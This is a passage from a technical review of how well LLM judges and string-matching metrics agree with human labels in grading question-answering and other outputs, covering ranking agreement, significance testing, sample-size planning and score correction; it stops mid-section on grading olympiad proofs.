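Thakur and colleagues (2024) compared agreement, scores and rankings more systematically. They had nine models answer 400 TriviaQA questions. The models were GPT-4 Turbo and the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and of three sizes of Llama 2. Eleven LLM judges and two kinds of string matching graded the answers. Three people labelled 1,200 answers and matched the majority label 98.5% of the time on average, so the researchers used only one annotator for each remaining answer.

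The next table compares agreement on single answers, measured by Scott's pi, with the errors in the nine models' scores. The errors and swapped pairs are calculated from the scores the paper lists for each judge.

| Metric | Scott's pi | Average error in score (points) | Largest error (points) | Swapped pairs, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 1.7 | 8.25 | 2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.88 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 2 |
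| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 1.9 | 4.25 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 10.1 | 18.25 | 3 |
| String matching (contains the reference) | 0.64 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 1 |
| Exact match | 0.47 | 29.2 | 56.25 | 7 |

The three large judges agree closely with people on single answers, and the scores they give models are usually within three points of the human scores. But Llama-3.1-70B gave the chat version of Llama-2-13B 64.75%, while people gave it 56.5%. This difference of 8.25 points is larger than the 5 points that the paper's abstract gives as the maximum for its best judges.

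Looser string matching ranked the models best, although its scores were far worse. It understated every model's score by at least ten points, but by fairly similar amounts, so it put only one pair of models in the wrong order. Thakur and colleagues conclude that a simple metric may be enough to find out which model is better, as long as nobody needs the actual scores. That is reasonable for models like these nine, whose prompts asked for short answers or showed examples of them, but it would be risky for a new model with a different style, as the InstructGPT results show. String matching also reduced GPT-4 Turbo's lead over the next model from 7.75 points to 2, so GPT-4 Turbo could have lost first place if its answers had been slightly wordier.

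Every metric in the table except exact match scored the chat version of Llama-2-13B above the chat version of Mistral 7B, while people scored it 4.25 points below. These metrics may all overrate the Llama model's answers. But string matching and language models work so differently that the human labels would be worth rechecking, especially since only one annotator labelled each answer.

Thakur and colleagues also estimated how lenient the judges were. They assumed that a judge assesses a share $P_c$ of answers correctly and accepts the rest at random with probability $P_+$. $P_c$ then equals Youden's $J$, the slope of the score formula. For most judges $P_+$ was well above one half, from 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.99 for Llama-2-70B. Leniency raises weak models' scores most, because they give the most wrong answers. When a dummy model replied "Sure" to every question, Llama-2-70B accepted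 a significant number of its replies.

### Few models, weak models and close models

EVOUNA ranks only five models, and any ranking from DIVER-QA would also cover only five. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orders either match the human ranking or differ from it by one swap of neighbouring models. A metric that ordered the models at random would therefore reach a tau of 0.8 or more about 4% of the time. If several metrics are tested, one could easily do so by luck.

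Outliers can also inflate tau. Suppose Wang and colleagues had added three very weak models that the GPT-3.5 judge placed last in the correct order. The judge would gain 18 correctly ordered pairs, and its tau would rise from −0.2 to 0.57, even though its ranking of the original five would be unchanged. An ordinary correlation between scores is even more sensitive, because one model far from the others can determine most of it. Researchers should recalculate the result with each model left out in turn, as was done for InstructGPT in the table, and report any large change.

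Most comparisons people care about are between similar models, and these are the hardest to get right. In Thakur and colleagues' data, human labels put only seven of the 36 pairs of models within five points of each other. The five better metrics in the table put a pair in the wrong order ten times in total, eight of them on those seven pairs. That is an error rate of 23% on close pairs and 1.4% on the others. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual tests of LLM judges on the same grounds in *The Progress Illusion*. They recommend testing judges on pairs of systems that are close in capability, because those are the systems developers typically compare.

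Some pairs of models are so close that they shouldn't count. Two of the models in Thakur and colleagues' study differ by 0.5 points, or two answers out of 400, and three of the metrics ranked them in the opposite order from the human labels. Relabelling a couple of answers could reverse the human order. One solution is to calculate pairwise accuracy only for pairs that the human labels clearly separate, and to list the rest as ties. Dropping those pairs without reporting them would make a metric look better than it will be in use.

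### Recent tests of judges on whole models

Since 2024, most work on rankings has concerned open-ended chat, where there is no reference answer and people choose the better of two replies. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges, counting each combination of a model and a prompt format separately. Each judge scored the replies of 63 systems to 500 prompts. The paper then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous replies. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a tau of 0.83, and several reward models with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.79 to 0.82.

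The judges that did best on an existing benchmark of single comparisons weren't always the best at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues attribute this to how errors are distributed, since a judge that makes few errors can still misplace a system if most of them favour it. But the two benchmarks also used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. How a judge was prompted mattered almost as much as which model it was. Asking for a score or a verbal rating worked better overall than asking the judge to compare each answer with a fixed reply.

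Some judges exaggerated the gaps between systems, which is the opposite of what the score formula predicts for yes/no grading. Where people preferred the stronger of two systems about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. This is probably because people differ in taste, while a single judge applies much the same taste every time.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested more recent judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes between nine systems. They had predicted that rankings would hold up even where single verdicts didn't, with a median tau above 0.8, but the median was 0.67.

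| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Kappa is low throughout, partly because each comparison has only one user's vote, and another user might have voted differently. Much of that noise averages out over thousands of votes, so a judge with a kappa of 0.27 can have a tau of 0.89. Noise is a much weaker explanation for low kappa when judges grade against a reference answer, because people usually agree on the verdict. Han and Kim also caution that the smaller judges' better results show only that their preferences are closer to the voters', not that their verdicts are more correct.

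Nine systems are also too few to tell from the rankings alone whether a judge favours particular systems. Taus of 0.89 and 0.67 differ by only four pairs out of 36. Han and Kim simulated judges that agreed with voters as often as the real ones but erred at random, and all five observed taus fell within the simulated range. Comparing each judge's preferences directly with the voters' did show that three of the five favoured systems from their own developer.

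Agreement between judges is sometimes offered as a substitute for human labels. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, four judges ranked the models almost identically, with an average pairwise tau of 0.913. The paper interprets this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality, but a shared bias could also produce agreement this close.

Han and Kim's data show that two judges can agree and both be wrong. Human votes clearly favoured one system in 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the human favourite in 22 of them and got the same pair wrong, so comparing their verdicts would not have exposed the error. Haiku and Luna agreed on a clear winner in eight pairs and were right in seven, but they left the other 15 undecided.

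The problem is worst when a judge is related to the systems it ranks. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates this with BM25, a keyword search method. If researchers define the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 gets a perfect score even if those results are poor. Adding more judges doesn't help if the systems were built to satisfy those judges.

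A benchmark like DIVER-QA can avoid most of these problems by reporting the human score and each metric's score, sensitivity and specificity for every candidate model. Readers can then see whether a metric's error rates are similar enough across models to trust its ranking, which they can't judge from a tau computed on five models.

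## How many labels does it take to show that one metric is better?

NLI+lex gave 27 more correct verdicts than GPT-4o on DIVER-QA's 3,000 answers, a lead of 0.9 percentage points. Whether the lead would hold up on other questions of the same kind depends mostly on how often the two metrics gave different verdicts. Balamurali and Cheng don't report that number or any significance test.

### McNemar's test

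Only answers on which the two metrics give different verdicts affect the lead. Let $b$ be the number on which only NLI+lex is right and $c$ the number on which only GPT-4o is, so that $b - c = 27$. If the metrics were equally accurate, each of the $b + c$ answers would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the difference $b - c$ would have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$. McNemar's test compares the difference with that standard deviation:

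$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If two metrics were equally accurate, $z$ would fall beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time, the usual threshold for significance. With a difference of 27, $z$ reaches 1.96 only if $b + c$ is at most 189. At that limit, NLI+lex alone would be right on 108 answers and GPT-4o alone on 81. Since NLI+lex made 465 errors in all, both metrics would be wrong on $465 - 81 = 384$ answers.

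| Answers with different verdicts | Shared errors | $z$ | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 428 | 2.69 | 0.007 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| 189 | 384 | 1.96 | 0.050 | 0.0 to 1.8 |
| 401 | 278 | 1.35 | 0.18 | −0.4 to 2.2 |
| 805 | 76 | 0.95 | 0.34 | −1.0 to 2.8 |

The p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large, in either direction, if the metrics were equally accurate. The last row shows roughly what would happen if their errors were unrelated. The true number of differing verdicts is probably between the extremes, because some answers are hard for any metric. Anyone can count these without human labels by running both metrics on the released answers.

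NLI+lex also leads plain NLI by 28 verdicts, and that lead is probably significant. If the word-match flag only turned rejections into acceptances, the two metrics differ on just 64 answers, with NLI+lex right on 46 and plain NLI right on 18. That gives a $z$ of 3.5 and a p-value of 0.0005. Two leads of almost the same size can therefore differ greatly in significance.

Readers often compare two metrics by checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap. Here the intervals are 84.5% ± 1.3 and 83.6% ± 1.3, which overlap heavily, but that comparison ignores the fact that both metrics graded the same answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference when two models answer the same questions, and the formula works equally well for two metrics:

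$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The more the metrics succeed and fail on the same answers, the smaller the standard error.

Different versions of McNemar's test can give different results near the threshold. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares them in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The version above sometimes had a false-positive rate over 5%, but never over 5.4%. The rate for the "exact" version, which uses binomial probabilities, barely rose above 3%, and this strictness made it miss real differences. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios. For 189 different verdicts on DIVER-QA, the mid-p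 value is just under 0.05 and the exact one is 0.058.

Before collecting labels, researchers can estimate how many they need. If the metrics give different verdicts on a share $d$ of answers and the true lead is $\delta$, the number of labelled answers that gives an 80% chance of a significant result is about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

| True lead | Verdicts differ on 5% | Verdicts differ on 10% | Verdicts differ on 20% |
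|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 160 | 310 | 630 |

DIVER-QA is large enough to detect leads of two or three points, but usually not a lead of one. Card and colleagues found in 2020 that language-processing test sets of ordinary size are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report as significant. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing evaluation results, cites that finding as its reason for including calculations of whether a test set is large enough to detect a given difference.

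Comparing more metrics also produces more false positives. DIVER-QA's nine metrics form 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally accurate, one or two pairs would probably look significant at the 0.05 level. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, under which the smallest of the 36 p-values must be below 0.05/36, or 0.0014, the next below 0.05/35, and so on. Researchers who care about only one comparison can avoid this correction by naming that comparison before they see the results.

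### Five answers to one question

McNemar's test assumes that the answers are independent, but DIVER-QA's five answers to each question share a reference answer, so a metric may misjudge them all together. The design effect measures how much information is lost. With $m$ answers per question and a correlation $\rho$ between answers to the same question, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

as *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, explains. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. If the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2 and DIVER-QA's 3,000 answers count as about 1,360.

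| Correlation within a question | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Most different verdicts for a significant lead of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3,000 | 189 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2,140 | 135 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 1,360 | 85 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 600 | 37 |

The correlation of 0.3 is assumed, but plausible. Miller reports standard errors for MGSM, a test of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating the translations of a question as related made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, the factor was 3.05. For a comparison of two metrics, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores, which may be higher or lower than the correlation for either metric alone. With a correlation of 0.3, NLI+lex's lead over GPT-4o would be significant only if the two shared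 at least 436 of NLI+lex's 465 errors.

The easiest remedy is to resample whole questions:

1. Draw 600 questions at random with replacement, 120 from each question set, and keep all five answers to every question drawn.
2. Calculate the difference in accuracy between the two metrics on these answers.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

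Resampling the questions preserves the correlation, so no one has to guess it. If several questions come from the same passage, as is common in *SQuAD*, resampling whole passages is safer.

This method needs many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals based on the normal distribution become unreliable below a few hundred data points, even when adjusted for clusters of related questions. It recommends a Bayesian model of the clusters instead. Resampling is also unreliable for small samples. In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), almost every kind of resampled interval was too narrow with fewer than 100 items.

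Resampling questions also doesn't show whether the result would hold for new candidate models. Testing that would require treating each model as a cluster, and DIVER-QA has only five models. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

### More answers or more votes?

With a fixed budget of votes, researchers can label many answers once or fewer answers several times. For comparing two metrics, labelling more answers is better. Suppose annotators independently give the wrong vote on a share $e$ of answers. Wherever the metrics differ, a wrong label credits the wrong metric, so the measured lead shrinks to $1-2e$ times the true lead. The expected $z$ is then proportional to

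$$(1-2e)\sqrt{n}.$$

DIVER-QA's 9,000 votes could have covered 9,000 answers once instead of 3,000 answers three times. If annotators err on 5% of answers, single votes give $0.9 \times \sqrt{9000}$, or 85. The majority of three votes is wrong on only 0.7% of answers, but gives $0.986 \times \sqrt{3000}$, or 54. Even if annotators err on 30% of answers, single votes give 38 and majority votes give 31.

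Miller reaches a similar conclusion about running a model several times on each question. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second run per question reduces the variance by a third, and unlimited runs reduce it by two thirds. Doubling the number of questions instead halves the variance.

The extra answers should be to new questions, because more answers to the existing ones would raise the design effect. Writing or finding new questions takes work that the calculation leaves out. Single votes are a poor choice if the benchmark will also report specificity, because a few wrong labels can distort it badly. A reasonable compromise is to publish a core set with several votes per answer and add a larger set with single votes for comparing metrics.

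### Can a judge replace an annotator?

A metric can be better than another and still not be good enough to use in place of people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes testing this by checking whether a judge matches a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's own members does.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the annotator left out.
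2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as that annotator, $\rho^f$, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge, $\rho^h$. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

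Calderon and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The test needs at least three annotators and 30 items. In their experiments, 50 to 100 items were usually enough with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with 0.1.

The allowance, $\varepsilon$, matters a lot on an easy task. In DIVER-QA, NLI+lex disagreed with all three annotators on between 341 and 465 answers, depending on how it graded the 124 answers on which the annotators split. Each of the three votes was the lone dissent on only about 41 answers on average. The annotators' average advantage, $\rho^h - \rho^f$, is therefore between 11 and 14 points. NLI+lex would probably fail with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and pass with 0.2, and it could pass or fail with 0.15. An allowance of 0.2 is very generous when the annotators agree 97% of the time.

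Skewed labels can also let a poor metric pass. If 95% of answers are correct, a metric that accepts everything trails a careful annotator by only about five points, so with a few hundred answers it would pass under any of the suggested allowances. In one of the paper's datasets, people gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores passed, while better models failed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

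*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) revises the test so that the same annotators no longer have to label every item. The revised test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the judge may increase disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by at most 10%.

This is much stricter where people agree closely. DIVER-QA's votes have an alpha of about 0.93, so alpha may fall by only 0.007. Replacing one vote in three with NLI+lex's verdict would lower alpha to between 0.71 and 0.76, so NLI+lex would clearly fail. A metric that accepts everything would fail too, because alpha corrects for chance agreement.

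Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. A judge passed if it was no worse than a typical annotator from the group. With step-by-step prompting, judges passed in 35% of the combinations of judge and dataset. About 100 items were often enough for the test, though yes/no labels need more items than labels with several categories. On an image dataset with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test compares a judge only with the group's annotators, so a judge can also pass because the annotators were poor.

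### Why high agreement isn't enough

Many researchers validate a judge on a small labelled sample, report a high kappa, and then run significance tests on the judge's scores as though people had given them. Arawjo simulated this practice with judges that had various biases and amounts of noise. On yes/no data, a higher kappa reduced the risk of false positives, but at a kappa of 0.81 about 37% of tests still found a difference that didn't exist, when the rate should have been 5%. On five-point scales, the risk was highest where agreement was "almost perfect", with a weighted kappa between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to normal only above 0.99.

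A small bias can cause this if it affects the compared groups differently. Suppose two models are both right on 70% of questions, and a judge rejects 95% of wrong answers from both. It accepts 95% of the first model's correct answers but only 90% of the second's, which are longer. Its kappa with people is 0.88 on the first model's answers and 0.81 on the second's. It scores the models at 68.0% and 64.5%. With 3,000 independent answers from each model, this difference would be statistically significant about four times in five, although the models are equally good. Grading more answers makes this false result more likely, because it reduces the random error but not the bias.

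Arawjo also shows the problem with real data. Trained raters had scored 860 essays by students learning English, who did almost equally well on each of the four topics. Six language models from different developers scored the same essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On 30 essays per topic, these averages had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores, which papers usually describe as "substantial" agreement. Across all the essays, the models' scores differed significantly between topics ($p = 0.0002$), but the human scores did not ($p = 0.47$). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06.

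### Correcting the scores

If a metric's sensitivity and specificity are known, the score formula from the previous section can be solved for the true accuracy:

$$p = \frac{s-(1-Sp)}{J}$$

The formula corrects NLI+lex's overall score of 63.7% to 72.9%, the share of answers that people accepted. But this correction works only if the metric has the same error rates on the model being scored. Suppose a new model has the same true accuracy, but NLI+lex accepts only 75% of its correct answers instead of 83%. The metric then gives it 57.8%, which the formula corrects to 65%, still eight points too low.

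Prediction-powered inference avoids this by measuring the metric's error on the answers in question. For a model's accuracy, it works like this:

1. The metric grades all $N$ answers and accepts a share $\bar f_N$.
2. People label a random sample of $n$ of these answers. They accept a share $\bar y_n$ of the sample, and the metric accepts a share $\bar f_n$ of it.
3. The estimate starts from the human share and adjusts it for how unusual the sample looks to the metric:

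$$\hat p = \bar y_n + \lambda(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

4. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty from the small human sample, which simply subtracting the metric's average error from every score would leave out.

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the metric's grades match human labels. A useless metric gets a weight near 0, so it barely changes the estimate from the human labels. Suppose people label 100 of DIVER-QA's answers and accept 77. NLI+lex accepts 68 of the same 100 but only 63.7% of all 3,000, so the sample apparently contains too many answers that are easy to accept. The best weight here is about 0.61, which lowers the estimate from 77% to $77 + 0.61 \times (63.7 - 68)$, or 74.4%, closer to the true 72.9%.

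The gain in precision is equivalent to having more human labels. Arawjo gives the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{N}\right)},$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the metric's scores and the human labels. For yes/no verdicts this is the MCC. NLI+lex has an MCC of 0.66, so $\rho^2$ is 0.436 and 100 labels among 3,000 answers act like about 173.

| Metric | $\rho^2$ on DIVER-QA | 100 human labels act like |
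|---|---|---|
| NLI+lex | 0.44 | 173 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 166 |
| BEM | 0.31 | 142 |
| BERTScore | 0.06 | 106 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 100 |

Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. By this standard, only NLI+lex, plain NLI and GPT-4o are worth using on DIVER-QA, and even these save less than half of the human labelling.

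The recommended minimum is 30 human labels for each condition, with an absolute minimum of 15. If the conditions are DIVER-QA's five candidate models, that means 150 labels. People should label all five models' answers to the same 30 randomly chosen questions. These minimums are enough for a workable correction but may not be enough to detect small differences. With 30 labels among 300 answers and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, the metric adds the equivalent of only 17 labels.

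Arawjo considers the correction mandatory, however high the agreement. It removes bias even if nobody knows its cause, but it relies on random sampling and sound human labels. In the essay example, the corrected analysis found no difference between topics ($p = 0.31$). Across 300 random selections of essays for people to score, it produced a false finding 3.7% of the time.

### Planning the human sample

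Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the same problem as two-stage sampling, a design from the literature on missing data. In the first stage, the judge grades every answer. In the second, people label a sample, and the researchers know each answer's probability $\pi_i$ of being in it. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - f_i)\right],$$

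where $f_i$ is the judge's verdict, $y_i$ is the human label, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if people labelled the answer and 0 otherwise. The judge's verdict stands in for every missing label. Each labelled answer then corrects the judge for itself and for the unlabelled answers it represents, so an answer with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, because the researchers set the probabilities themselves.

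To match the precision of $n^*$ human labels, the required number is

$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^*-\rho^2}.$$

This is the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ solved for the number of human labels. In one of Kim's examples, a study needs the precision of 200 human labels and $\rho^2$ is 0.70. If the judge grades 2,000 answers, 65 human labels are enough. However many answers the judge grades, the study needs at least $n^*(1-\rho^2)$ human labels, which is 60 here. With NLI+lex on DIVER-QA's 3,000 answers, matching the precision of 200 human labels would take 117, and the minimum would be 113.

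$\rho^2$ has to be estimated from a pilot, and if the pilot overestimates it, the study will have too few labels. If a study assumed $\rho^2 = 0.70$ and the metric turned out to be only as good as NLI+lex, the 65 labels would be equivalent to 112 instead of 200.

Labelling a larger share of the kinds of answers that the judge grades badly reduces the total number of labels needed. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 answers, in which $\rho^2$ is 0.8 for one group and 0.3 for the other. The smallest design that matches 200 labels takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The saving never exceeded 13% in Kim's comparisons. For DIVER-QA, this would probably mean labelling more of the MedQA answers, where the leading metrics are least accurate.

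### Tuning on other data

All these methods assume that nobody used the labelled answers to design the metric. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts on 200 labelled answers, and all ten are really 84% accurate. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.6 points, so if the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average. The extra four points are luck and would disappear on new answers. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same answers, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

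Tuning a judge's prompt to fit the labelled answers also undermines prediction-powered inference. The judge then makes fewer errors on those answers than on the rest, so the correction comes out too small. Arawjo warns that even reading the disagreements and informally rewording the prompt has this effect. The same applies to choosing a cutoff, picking examples for the prompt, or selecting the best of several judges. When Omar and colleagues counted a judge as passing if any of up to five prompting methods passed, the pass rate rose from 35% to 47%. Some of that increase may be luck, because they chose the best method on the same items they used for the test.

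Balamurali and Cheng avoided the problem, because neither NLI+lex's weights nor its cutoff depended on the test labels. Anyone who wants to tune a metric on DIVER-QA can split it by question, as described earlier. Setting aside 20 questions from each set would provide 500 answers for tuning and leave 2,500 for testing.

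## How well do current metrics match people, and where do they still fail?

On short factual answers with a reliable reference, LLM judges tested in 2026 match the human majority about as often as a single annotator does. They do worse on long transcripts and mathematical proofs. On research reports, experts agree with one another so rarely that a judge's low agreement with them is hard to interpret.

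### Short answers with a reference

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DocScope*, tested five judges for a benchmark of 1,124 questions about PDF documents that average 51 pages. The reference answers average only five tokens, so the grading is much like DIVER-QA's. The judges graded 150 answers that people had also labelled. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest accuracy, 97.3%, with a kappa of 0.946, and the other four had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.7%. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.6-Plus.

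Skewed labels don't explain these high figures, because an accuracy of 97.3% gives a kappa of 0.946 only if about half the answers are correct. The annotators also agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89. The paper reports their "majority agreement rate" as 97.3%, which fits three annotators who each differed from the majority on about four answers. Qwen3.6-Plus also differed from the majority on four.

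The ranking of the five judges means little, because the best made four errors and the worst made six. The 95% confidence interval for the best judge's accuracy runs from about 93% to 99%. Confirming a lead of 1.3 points would take about 1,300 labels, by the formula in the previous section, if the two judges' verdicts differ on 3% of answers.

The lead over an older method is much clearer. Feng and colleagues graded the same answers with the procedure from an earlier benchmark, MMLongBench-Doc, and found it only about 80% accurate. In that procedure, GPT-4o extracts a short answer from the reply, and separate rules for each answer type then compare it with the reference. The extraction step can fail when a long reply never states its final answer explicitly.

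Several weaker judges can also do well together. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), whose method was later published as *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad), had two models grade every answer and used a third only when the first two disagreed. As with human votes, this gives the same result as always asking all three. The first two judges were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and the third was GPT-3.5. Five models gave 7,500 answers to questions from five sets, and three graduate students supplied the human verdicts without knowing which model wrote each answer.

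The table shows kappa with the human majority on four of the sets, averaged over four candidate models. AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions. String matching here is the looser kind, which checks whether the answer contains the reference.

| Metric | AmbigQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| BERTScore, cutoff 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
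| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Vote of the three judges | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The three judges' combined vote beats the best single judge on every set, so the judges must often err on different answers. Kappa is lowest on TriviaQA partly because most answers there are correct. The first two judges disagreed on up to 20.3% of a model's TriviaQA answers, so grading an answer took at most 2.2 verdicts on average instead of three. On FreshQA, whose questions include recent events, they disagreed on up to 44.3%.

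How accurate a judge needs to be depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. *PersonalAI 2.0* (Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to evaluate a system that searches a graph of stored facts before it answers. The system scored nine points higher than earlier methods, on average, on two sets of multi-step questions. If two systems each get half of their answers right and the judge has the same specificity for both, its sensitivity would have to be 18 points higher for one system than for the other to create a false nine-point gap. A difference that large is possible, as Bing Chat's answers showed in EVOUNA, but unlikely for two systems that answer in a similar style. *PersonalAI 2.0* found no significant difference between its system and a rival, HippoRAG 2, on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where even a small bias in the judge could hide or reverse a real difference.

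### Answers without a simple reference

Many tasks have no single short answer to compare with the candidate's. RuVerBench falls between these tasks and short-answer ones because each item has a single requirement to check. Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest balanced accuracy on research reports (94.7), and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding logs (89.4). Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone can download, came second on the reports and fourth on the logs. Llama-3.1-8B, which was useless on DIVER-QA, scored 51.6 on the reports, where guessing scores 50.

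The judges have some large weaknesses that these averages don't show. On the coding logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on requirements about planning but only 72.1 on those about tool use, which often require the judge to check every tool call in the log. The benchmark is also slightly easier than real use, because Peng and colleagues first removed about 6% of the requirements as ambiguous or unverifiable.

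The three strongest judges mostly failed on different items. Their errors overlapped by 16% on the reports and 21% on the logs. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, and the judges are about equally accurate, each judge shares about 28% of its errors on the reports with each of the others. A majority vote of all three would then make between 28% and 83% as many errors as one judge alone. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps less. Peng and colleagues found that nearly all the gain came within three to five votes, because repetition removes random variation but not the errors a judge makes every time.

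**Agent transcripts.** *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can find an agent's mistakes and explain them. The agents handled customer-support requests and data-science tasks, and the judges read each step and flagged any they thought contained an error. Three experienced data scientists then labelled 1,131 flags, deciding whether the step contained an error and, if so, whether the judge had explained it correctly. Their alpha was 0.78 on a batch that all three labelled.

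| Judge | Steps flagged | Step contained an error | Explanation also correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |

The percentages come from the paper's pooled counts. Its abstract gives about 88% and 65% for the strongest judge, close to Qwen3-235B's results on one of the three combinations of agent and task. More reasoning clearly helped GPT-OSS-120B, but even the better judges explained only about three in five of their flags correctly. Anyone who uses such explanations to debug an agent will often look for the wrong cause.

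Annotators reviewed only flagged steps, since searching whole transcripts for missed errors would have taken much longer. The labels therefore measure precision, the share of flags that are right, but not recall, the share of all errors that a judge finds. A judge that flagged only one obvious mistake would have perfect precision. Relative recall can still be calculated, because every judge graded the same transcripts. Qwen3-235B, the judge with the highest precision, correctly flagged and explained 148 errors, while GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort did so for 250, so Qwen3-235B missed many errors that GPT-OSS-120B found.

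**Mathematical proofs.** Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem against a reference is fairly easy, but a solution can reach the right answer through an invalid step, and a proof may have no final answer to check. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) created 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US mathematical olympiad, each graded from 0 to 7 points. They took a correct proof, chose a target grade at random, and inserted errors, such as an unjustified lemma, that would lose the right number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts then graded the results.

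The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade more than small ones:

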